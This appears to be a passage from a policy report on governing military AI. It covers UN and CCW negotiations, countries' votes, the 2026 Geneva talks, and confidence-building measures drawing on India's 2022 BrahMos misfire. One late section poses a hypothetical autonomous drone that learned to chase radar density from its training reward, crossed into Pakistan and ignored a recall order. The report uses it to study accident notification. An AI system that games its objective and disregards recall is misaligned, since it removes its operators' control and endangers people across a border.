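The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. If each had an independent 1% chance of objecting (an invented figure), the chance that nobody objected would be only 28% (0.99^128). Most governments avoid being the only objector, but Russia has been willing to object alone, even over procedure. In November 2024 it would confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting only if they restricted observers, so the states met informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections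 to civil society* (2024). The advantage of consensus is that the main military powers have accepted anything the CCW adopts.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote. Its resolutions on military AI are recommendations, but it can also adopt treaties. In 2013, the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

At the REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, the hosts circulate a text and each government decides whether to endorse it. No government can block the text, and it is not binding. In February 2026, 35 of 85 countries endorsed the third summit's text. According to Bruun and colleagues, some governments told the UN that initiatives outside it could fragment the debate.

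The United States wrote the Political Declaration, and Israel, Turkey and South Korea have endorsed it. A missing endorsement is hard to interpret because a government may have refused, skipped the meeting or never received an invitation. UN votes are better evidence because they record opposition and abstention separately.

The venues also cover different systems. The CCW talks are about weapons, so they do not cover a database like Lavender, which recommends people to an officer as targets. The other three venues can address such software.

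### How ten governments voted

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted two relevant resolutions. In Resolution 80/57, it asked CCW members to finish their draft text on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". In Resolution 80/58, which concerns military AI more broadly, it set up three days of informal talks.

| Country | 80/57, autonomous weapons | 80/58, military AI |
|---|---|---|
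| Russia | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained |
| Turkey | Abstained | In favour (co-sponsor) |
| South Korea | In favour or absent | In favour (sponsor) |
| Pakistan | In favour or absent | In favour (co-sponsor) |
| India | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
| Azerbaijan | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
| UAE | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
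| Qatar | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |

The vote on the autonomous weapons resolution was 164 to six, with seven abstentions. The vote on the military AI resolution was 167 to five, with five abstentions, and the United Nations reports the same 167 to five count. The published results list the states that voted against or abstained, but not the 16 UN members that cast no vote on each resolution.

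Turkey and Poland helped sponsor a resolution that led only to discussion, but abstained on one that pointed towards negotiations.

The United States and Israel have hardened their positions. The United States voted for the earlier versions of both resolutions in 2024 and against their successors a year later. Israel abstained on the 2024 autonomous weapons resolution, then voted against its successor. Turkey and Saudi Arabia also abstained in 2024, while the UAE voted in favour, according to the voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

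The American delegation said that even informal talks on military AI put states on an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The delegation was objecting to where the talks might lead, so its objection would apply however governments described the risks.

### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

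The talks took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that they were the first UN gathering of states and non-governmental organisations on military AI in general. The mandate published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) let governments discuss opportunities, challenges, proposed norms and next steps, but did not call for any agreement. UNODA was to write a factual summary for the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

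India co-sponsored the exchanges and argued there that human accountability must remain central to military decisions involving AI, according to NDTV. In October its representative reminded the First Committee of that co-sponsorship in the speech that presented India's evaluation framework.

India's support for these talks fits its wish to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), Resolution 79/239, began the process and goes beyond use by affirming that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, including development. But this refers to existing law, so a government can accept it while opposing new rules for developers.

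Searches found no First Committee resolution on military AI from autumn 2026. The General Assembly voted on the two previous ones in December, so another may still follow.

### Reliability and control in the draft texts

The CCW's expert group spent 2024 to 2026 on a narrow mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding document. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of comments.

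Human control stayed in the text, but in flexible wording. Some states wanted "meaningful human control", but the chair proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states had endorsed by 2025. This wording would let an armed force argue that limits set before launch are enough on the open sea, but that someone must watch the weapon when it is over a town.

States still disagreed about whether humanitarian law already requires human control and judgment. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held that it does. The United States regarded control and judgment as useful guidance on how to comply. The difference matters for a drone without a radio, which nobody can control after launch. If the law requires control, launching the drone over a town could be illegal even if it hits only soldiers. If control is only guidance, legality depends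 on whether the attack itself respected distinction, proportionality and precaution.

India and Israel had more practical reservations. They and others asked whether control would be required during design, deployment and use, or only in some of these phases. The question is fair, because a person can control a weapon's design by choosing its training data and still be unable to stop it in flight.

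Concerns about reliability had less effect. Reaching Critical Will reported that before the March 2026 session, some participants complained that the chair's text left out previously agreed language on "predictability, traceability, and reliability". One delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems.

The report does not identify who asked for the deletion. Russia is an obvious candidate, because it had told the UN in 2025 that the same three words had no place in the debate. The chair may also have removed the words to avoid a Russian veto, or another government may have objected. It is unclear whether the words were restored before the group finished in September.

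Predictability is central to the humanitarian case for a treaty. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". A text that requires control but omits predictability can still address this problem indirectly, since nobody can control effects they cannot foresee. But it would be harder to test weapons against such a text, because testers can measure how often a drone behaves as expected more easily than whether an officer exercised judgment.

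The definition of an autonomous weapon became stricter in one way. On the last day of the September session, the chair explained that it depends on what a system "is capable of", not its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group had rejected proposals based on purpose. If a Kargu-2 can search for its own targets, its maker could not avoid the definition by calling it a manually operated drone. A software update alone could also bring a drone under the definition.

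The chair also distinguished between two kinds of target group. The exception for a "specific group of targets" can apply if officers pick out a particular convoy and send a munition against it, because they have chosen the targets themselves. It does not apply if they tell the munition to attack any lorry in a valley, because the software then selects which lorries to attack.

Turkey accepted the September text on conditions that would limit its effect. Its representative said "control" and "human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a weapon could act autonomously within limits a person had approved earlier. This is close to Russia's position that limits set before launch are a form of human control.

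Turkey also interpreted the word "must", which appears in several paragraphs of the text, as only restating each state's existing obligations. One of those paragraphs covers legal reviews of weapons. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that requires its members to review new weapons, so on this reading the paragraph adds nothing to Turkey's duties. India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States are not parties either and could make the same argument.

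Turkey's last condition was that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, or limit legitimate research. Source code and training data would help a buyer find out why a classifier fails. Turkey had suggested registration systems for tracing decisions in its own UN paper. That suggestion is compatible with the condition, because a state can share a log of what a weapon did without revealing how its maker trained it.

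*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on 4 September that agreement was in doubt. But according to the United Nations, the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus that evening.

### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. By then many states wanted to go further. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Pakistan was the only one of the ten governments in the table to join that statement. According to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, the number of supporters passed 70 in March 2026, after a group of African states joined.

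During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news site, described the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument "or open to negotiating" one. A government that is open to talks may still reject the result, so the number of firm supporters was probably lower.

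A procedural dispute took up time first. The day before the opening, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak. Russia then blocked the agenda on Monday.

The main argument was about a mandate for the next two years. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows it draft by draft:

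| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
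| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 draft, and both were gone by 3:30. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind.

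This account depends on what people told Løvold about closed meetings, and Løvold works for Lex International, a Geneva group that supports a treaty. Jurist independently confirms the outcome and the opposition of both Russia and the United States. It reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. The evidence linking a country to particular wording changes is much stronger for Russia. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text during the week but attributes the last deletions only to Russia.

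A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. The important difference is that the cybercrime committee was told to produce a convention, whereas the CCW group has to produce an "instrument" and then recommend whether it should be binding. Any member can block that decision too.

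Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". That description has some basis, since the old mandate was only for elements of an instrument and the new one, for 2027 and 2028, is for the instrument itself. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its criticism is also justified, because states could spend two years on a text and end up with another voluntary document.

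Searches turned up no statement by Israel, India or Turkey from the November conference, so their positions have to be inferred from earlier evidence. In September Lex International listed India and Israel with the United States and Russia as key opponents of negotiations, according to Civilsdaily, an Indian site for civil service candidates. This account is second-hand, and Lex International favours negotiations. Israel's UN votes support the claim that it is an opponent. India's record is more mixed, since it neither voted against nor abstained on the resolution that looked ahead to negotiations.

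In September, Turkey told the expert group that its work should not lead to a binding instrument or become the foundation of one. A mandate that left the legal form open would have suited Turkey better than one that promised a treaty, whether or not Turkey spoke in November.

### Do ideas or interests block agreement?

One explanation for the deadlock is that governments understand the risks differently. If Russia thinks of reliability as an engineering matter and Austria thinks of human control as a legal duty, they will read the same sentence differently. For example, governments have disagreed about which functions define an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that a weapon identify, select and engage targets. They argued that leaving out "identify" would bring guided missiles into the talks. New Zealand, Switzerland and others replied that selecting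 a target already includes identifying it. A heat-seeking missile is hard to classify under either wording, so even a government with no stake in the outcome would face this problem.

The other explanation is that governments first decide whether they want to be bound by rules, then choose a view of risk that supports the decision. Press coverage of the November talks mostly gave this explanation. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to opposition from big arms producers, and The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, describes countries that have the technology as reluctant.

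These countries do have something to lose. Dawn reports that researchers at the Future of Life Institute have tracked the deployment of about 200 autonomous weapon systems in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. The institute separately estimates that Russia has sent about 3,000 Veter attack drones to Ukraine. It campaigns for a treaty, so its counts may be high. The same article quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who was not convinced that existing law is insufficient and suggested that autonomous weapons might endanger civilians less than conventional ones.

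But owning or making weapons does not fully predict a government's position. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden all have large arms industries and joined the 42 countries that were ready to negotiate in 2025. Saudi Arabia buys most of its weapons abroad and abstained on both resolutions. One can match almost any position to some interest after the fact, so the explanation needs a test that could disprove it.

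Two cases provide such a test, because one factor changed while the other stayed much the same. The United States reversed its votes between 2024 and 2025, but the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons did not change, so a new view of how weapons fail is unlikely to explain the reversal. Bruun and colleagues point to the change of administration, greater geopolitical tension and objections to the resolution's wording. Turkey voted differently on two resolutions on the same day, and its idea of risk cannot have changed between them. The resolutions differed in how likely they were to lead to binding rules.

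Pakistan and South Korea disagree about a treaty even though their UN papers named nearly the same kinds of failure.

The strongest evidence that different ideas of risk were not the main obstacle to negotiations comes from the CCW itself. In September its members, including Russia and the United States, accepted a text that covered human control, judgment and the definition of an autonomous weapon. Eleven weeks later, they could not agree to negotiate on that basis. If those differences had been the main obstacle, the September text should have made agreement in November easier. The text may have passed only because its wording was vague enough to hide the differences. But Turkey's statement suggests another reason, that governments could accept a description as long as it committed them to nothing.

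Interests therefore explain better than ideas why some governments refuse to be bound, though ideas better explain which words they dispute. Governments did not simply invent these ideas for the negotiations. Russian engineers distrusted undefined standards of reliability before the latest drafts existed, though their objection was also convenient for diplomats who wanted no standard at all. A more exact definition of reliability would answer the engineers' objection, but it would probably not change the Russian government's instructions to its diplomats.

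States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some might do so if the CCW failed, according to Le Poidevin. They could then use majority votes to adopt strong rules on predictability and control, but Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out. Even members may leave when they feel threatened, as some European states recently left the landmine ban because they feared Russia. The treaty could still affect exporters such as Turkey if their customers joined, because those customers could no longer buy drones that broke the rules.

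## Which confidence-building measures could work

Russia and the United States opposed a mandate for treaty talks in November 2026, but governments can make accidental war less likely without a treaty. Unlike arms control, which limits weapons, confidence-building measures mostly leave weapons in place and give the other side information, such as notice of an exercise or a phone call after an accident, so that it is less likely to misread what it sees.

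### Precedents from the Cold War

Confidence-building measures depend on a shared interest in avoiding accidental conflict, which even governments prepared to fight each other may have. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972, after a series of accidents between their ships and aircraft, they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave the two navies ways to communicate their movements, and set up regular consultations. Neither navy had to reveal its orders, because each could check compliance by watching how the other's ships behaved, such as whether one had cut across another's bow.

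In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would include rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces, notice of deployments in disputed areas, and possibly a hotline. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) calls for a legally binding agreement of this kind in *Responsible by Design* (2025), and Horowitz renewed the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Horowitz co-wrote the first text, helped draft the second and wrote the third, so the three are not independent support for the idea.

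The commission credits the 1972 agreement with dramatically reducing the risk of unintended clashes. This is hard to prove, because relations between Washington and Moscow were improving at the same time. The United States and China signed two agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. Border agreements between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020. However, both sides generally avoided using firearms, as they had agreed, which CNAS thinks probably kept the death toll down.

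In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues at UNIDIR recommend that the UN develop practical measures and that regional organisations adapt them to local conditions. Working through regional organisations suits Singapore and Indonesia, whose regional bloc, ASEAN, already runs a security forum. It suits India and Pakistan less well because their regional organisation has not held a summit since 2014.

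### Exchanging test practice

Governments could tell each other how they test military AI without revealing the results. A useful description would cover who approves a weapon, which conditions testers try, and whether they retest after a software update. The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of weapons. It promotes the practice but keeps individual reviews secret.

The main benefit is less pressure to hurry. A government that expects its rival to skip tests may skip its own, and evidence that the rival is testing properly weakens that excuse. The drawback is that better testing also gives an enemy better weapons, so neighbours have to decide whether they fear an enemy drone that works more than one that goes astray.

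Russia has left room for this measure by telling the UN that exchanging information on "specific practical measures" to implement the CCW's 2019 guiding principles would strengthen confidence. One of those principles makes risk assessment part of the design, testing and deployment of new weapons. Other governments could therefore ask Russia about testing without asking it to accept "reliability" as an international standard. For example, Russia lists "specification of readiness criteria" among its ways of reducing risk, so another government could ask who sets those criteria for a drone that cannot receive an order to stop. Even a partial answer would add to what is publicly known about Russia's 2022 Concept. However, Russia calls negotiations on "rules of behaviour" premature, so it seems willing to exchange information but not to agree on a common test.

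The Global Commission's report recommends publishing test standards. India could contribute by publishing the criteria in its ETAI framework. Singapore's defence ministry and South Korea's defence and foreign ministries commented on the report, so they are at least taking part in the discussion. Turkey refuses to share source code or training data, but it could still describe its test procedures, since a description would contain neither.

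Cheating would be hard to detect. A government could publish an excellent procedure and ignore it in wartime, and outsiders might find out only from wreckage, a leaked report or a contract that doesn't mention testing. Such exchanges are easy to start but provide weak evidence of what an armed force does.

### Marking autonomous systems

Armed forces could use paint, lights or a radio signal to mark vehicles that act on their own. This would disclose that nobody is directly at the controls, so foreign crews would know that a radio warning might not reach a person. Civilian ships already use a similar signal. A vessel that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other, and other captains keep clear without knowing whether its engine or its rudder has failed.

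A vehicle's autonomy is harder to mark than a broken rudder because it can change during a mission. A Kargu-2 looks the same whether a soldier or the software chooses its target. Horowitz and Scharre note that even operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing, and a foreign captain looking at a coloured light knows much less. A false marking would become obvious only if the vehicle's behaviour contradicted it. In war, a radio signal would also reveal the vehicle's position, so marking is mainly useful in peacetime.

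None of the governments covered here is known to have proposed such markings. Russia opposes putting highly automated weapons in a "special" category for restrictions, and it might see a marking as a first step towards one. Unmanned patrol boats would be the easiest place to start, because sailors already rely on lights and radio signals to identify each other.

### Limits on where they operate

Two governments could keep autonomous systems out of a border strip, a demilitarised zone or an airline route. They would have to disclose little more than the area's boundaries, and each would gain some time to react. A strip ten kilometres deep gives four minutes' warning of a drone flying at 150 km/h, but only about ten seconds' warning of a supersonic missile.

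Radar can show that an aircraft has crossed a border but not whether a person was flying it. A rule that covers all uncrewed aircraft would therefore be much easier to check than one that covers only autonomous ones. Cheating would still be hard to distinguish from an accident, because jamming can push a drone across the border against its owner's wishes.

Russia accepts geographic limits if each state sets its own. India and Pakistan have gone further by agreeing on limits with each other. A 1991 agreement keeps their combat aircraft away from each other's airspace, and a 2005 agreement requires both to keep the flight paths of missile tests away from the border. The harder problem is political, because a government that withdraws its drones from a disputed area may appear to be giving up its claim. Such limits are therefore most realistic along lines that both armies already observe.

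### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

A promise that people will make every nuclear launch decision reassures an opponent that a software error alone cannot start a nuclear war, and it requires no technical disclosure. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a government would also lose little if the other side cheated, because most governments would promise only what they already intended to do. But cheating would be very hard to detect, since a command bunker looks the same from outside whether or not its computers can order a launch.

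Some governments have a reason to refuse limits on automating nuclear retaliation. A leader who fears being killed in a surprise attack might want a machine that retaliates automatically. Most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system describe something close to this, although experts disagree about how it worked. Horowitz argues that states confident they could retaliate after a first strike are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. By that logic, Pakistan is more tempted to automate than India because it fears that surveillance could expose its launchers, although Pakistan is the one warning against automation.

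France, Britain, the United States and China have all said that humans will keep control of their nuclear weapons. The Global Commission adds Russia, but it cites only a joint paper by the three Western powers and a news report on talks between the American and Chinese presidents. Russia's vote against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command does not prove that it rejects human control, because France, Britain and the United States also voted against it, according to the Indian think tank ORF. India and Pakistan did not oppose the resolution. Israel voted against it but does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly describe how it controls them.

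The promise also leaves out the software that warns of an attack. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. Developers would have to train AI for this job on simulations, because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to use. An officer who trusted the AI more than Petrov trusted his system could pass on a false alarm.

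### Notifying accidents: the BrahMos launch of 2022

Of the five measures, India and Pakistan most clearly needed accident notices on 9 March 2022, when an unarmed Indian BrahMos cruise missile landed in Pakistan. At 6:43 that evening, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object over India that then turned towards Pakistan, according to a military statement in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). The missile came down near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50 (Newsweek Pakistan, 2022). It damaged some houses but killed nobody.

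According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because a first assessment suggested that something was wrong. Bloomberg also reported that Indian officers shut down their missile systems to prevent further launches but did not call Pakistan on the two armies' hotline. Both accounts are anonymous, and Pakistani sources might want to stress their country's restraint, but neither government has published a fuller account of those minutes.

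Pakistan made the incident public on 10 March. India took 48 hours to confirm it and blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (Kimball, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, 2022). On 12 March, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected such "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint investigation (*Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile*, 2022). Three days later, India's defence minister still would not tell parliament which missile it was, where it had come from or which service had fired it, according to The Wire, an Indian news site.

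India then changed its explanation. In August its air force blamed officers for departing from standard procedure and dismissed three of them (Kadidal, 2022, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*). In 2024 the air force told a court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box (Editorji, *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*). In 2023 a government lawyer had admitted to the same court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war" (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*).

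India and Pakistan did not lack agreements. Their 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents, whose text India's Ministry of External Affairs has published, even requires each to notify the other "immediately". But none of the existing arrangements produced a call:

| Arrangement | What it provides | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Military hotline | Direct contact between senior commanders | India did not use it |
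| 1991 airspace agreement | Prompt notice and investigation of accidental violations | India stayed silent for two days |
| 2005 missile test agreement | At least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests | BrahMos is a cruise missile, and nobody can announce an accident in advance |
| 2007 nuclear accidents agreement | Immediate notice of a nuclear weapons accident that risks fallout or nuclear war | The missile carried no warhead |

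CASS, a Pakistani think tank, argues that India's silence violated the 1991 agreement. That agreement's detailed rules are about aircraft, so India could dispute whether it covers a missile. The 2007 agreement may not have been in force, since *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) announced an extension only until 2022.

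A better agreement would cover any weapon that crosses the border by mistake, whatever its type or payload. The notice could be short, giving the time, the place, whether anyone ordered the launch and whether more weapons may follow. It would not need to reveal the weapon's range, its software or the cause of the mistake. Seven minutes is too short to consult a minister, so a duty officer would need the authority to send the notice alone.

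An agreement to notify a neighbour of accidental missile launches would give the neighbour a reason to hold its fire when a call comes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a commander thinks an incoming missile is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. After an accident, the missile's owner calls to say so 90% of the time. An attacker calls and falsely claims an accident 30% of the time. A call then raises the chance that the launch was an accident to 75%, but silence lowers it to 12.5%. Because the agreement makes silence more alarming, an army that signs one must be able to place the call every time.

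India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every January under a separate agreement that bars attacks on them. Both have kept to it through good and bad periods, according to the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024). The exchange happens on a fixed date and embarrasses nobody, whereas an accident notice requires an officer to admit a mistake to the enemy within minutes. Regular practice calls would make such notices easier to give.

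A state that failed to report an incident would be easy to catch, because its neighbour would have the wreckage. A false claim that the incident was an accident would be harder to expose. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, observes that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. An attacker could send a drone to test air defences and call it a stray. Repeated incursions would normally expose the lie, but one faulty update could also send three identical drones across a border in the same week.

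India and Pakistan have already accepted notification duties in principle. Russia's objection to "rules of behaviour" makes a general agreement unlikely for now but does not rule out telephone calls between two armies. Israel took no position on accident notices in its UN paper.

### An accident the owner cannot explain

Suppose the stray weapon had been an armed Indian drone that searches for radars by itself. Its developers scored it in training on how many radars it found, and it learned to go where radars were densest. One night it crosses into Pakistan, circles an air-defence site and ignores a recall order. Engineers find no broken part and no sign of hacking. The drone is misaligned, but that night Indian officials know only that they cannot explain what it is doing.

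If India lost control of a drone near Pakistan, it would have more time to respond than it had after its accidental missile launch in 2022, because a drone can circle for hours. India could call Pakistan while the danger was still developing and tell it to shoot the drone down. That would be riskier if India had adopted another of Horowitz and Scharre's ideas and publicly declared that its autonomous vehicles will fire back when attacked. Such a declaration may deter deliberate attacks, but it should exempt vehicles that their owner has disowned.

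Pakistan would also want to know whether more drones were coming. In the 2022 BrahMos launch, a crew had mishandled the missiles on one launcher. But every drone with the same software could share the same flaw, so India could honestly assure Pakistan only by grounding them all, nor could it promise a repair. Pakistan was dissatisfied with "a technical malfunction" in 2022, and "we do not know" might satisfy it even less. That answer would at least remain true, whereas India had to revise its first explanation of the BrahMos launch within six months.

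A joint investigation would also be harder. Inspectors can examine a connector without learning much about a missile's guidance, but investigating an unexplained decision may lead them to the training data. India would probably refuse to share the data, but it could release a log like the one Kim Myung-joo proposed for South Korean weapons.

There is some support for the view that governments should agree on what misalignment is before they try to report cases of it. Horowitz and Scharre blame disagreement over basic definitions for part of the failure to develop norms in cyberspace. If both sides define an accident as a malfunction, India's lawyers could conclude that a drone that had not malfunctioned had not had an accident, so India did not have to give notice.

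An accident notice needs only a shared definition of an accident, provided that the definition depends on intention rather than cause. The BrahMos case is good evidence for this. India's account of the cause changed twice, but its most important message to Pakistan, that nobody had ordered an attack, stayed the same. The definition could cover any weapon that enters another country's territory or attacks its forces when no authorised person intended it to, whether the cause is a loose connector, a jammed receiver, poisoned data or a misaligned drone. The American directive's term "unintended engagement" works in much the same way.

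A shared idea of misalignment becomes important after the call. Testers who look only for broken parts would find nothing wrong with the radar-hunting drone and return it to service. After a second incursion, Pakistan would have good reason to doubt India's next notice. The two sides could exchange test practices and still miss the problem if neither asked what a system's training had rewarded. Because the shared idea matters after the call, governments can start with notices and work out the vocabulary later, perhaps from the incidents themselves. The Global Commission's proposed repository of AI incidents would help if its entries recorded what a system did as well as the cause its owner reported.

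### Armenia and Azerbaijan, Israel and Iran

For Armenia and Azerbaijan, keeping uncrewed aircraft out of a strip along the border may be a better start than an exchange about testing, because each side could check compliance by radar without trusting the other's word. The two countries initialled a peace agreement in August 2025, but for decades each had accused the other of breaking ceasefires, so neither would readily believe a claim of accident. Azerbaijan did admit its mistake when it shot down a Russian helicopter in 2020, but Russia was a much stronger power that it had strong reason to placate. Azerbaijan also has no published position on military AI failure that an exchange about testing could build on.

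Confidence-building measures would be harder to establish between Israel and Iran, which have no diplomatic relations and have fought two wars since June 2025. Israel began the first war partly with drones that its agents had hidden inside Iran. A government that relies on secret attacks benefits from doubt about who was responsible, and even if it honestly reported an accident, the report would look like another deception.

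Enemies can still pass messages through a third party. In June 2025, President Trump thanked Iran for giving early notice of its missile attack on the Al Udeid air base in Qatar. Both governments wanted the exchange of strikes to end there. Israel and Iran could similarly use an intermediary if a drone went astray during a ceasefire, but during a war neither would have much reason to believe the message.
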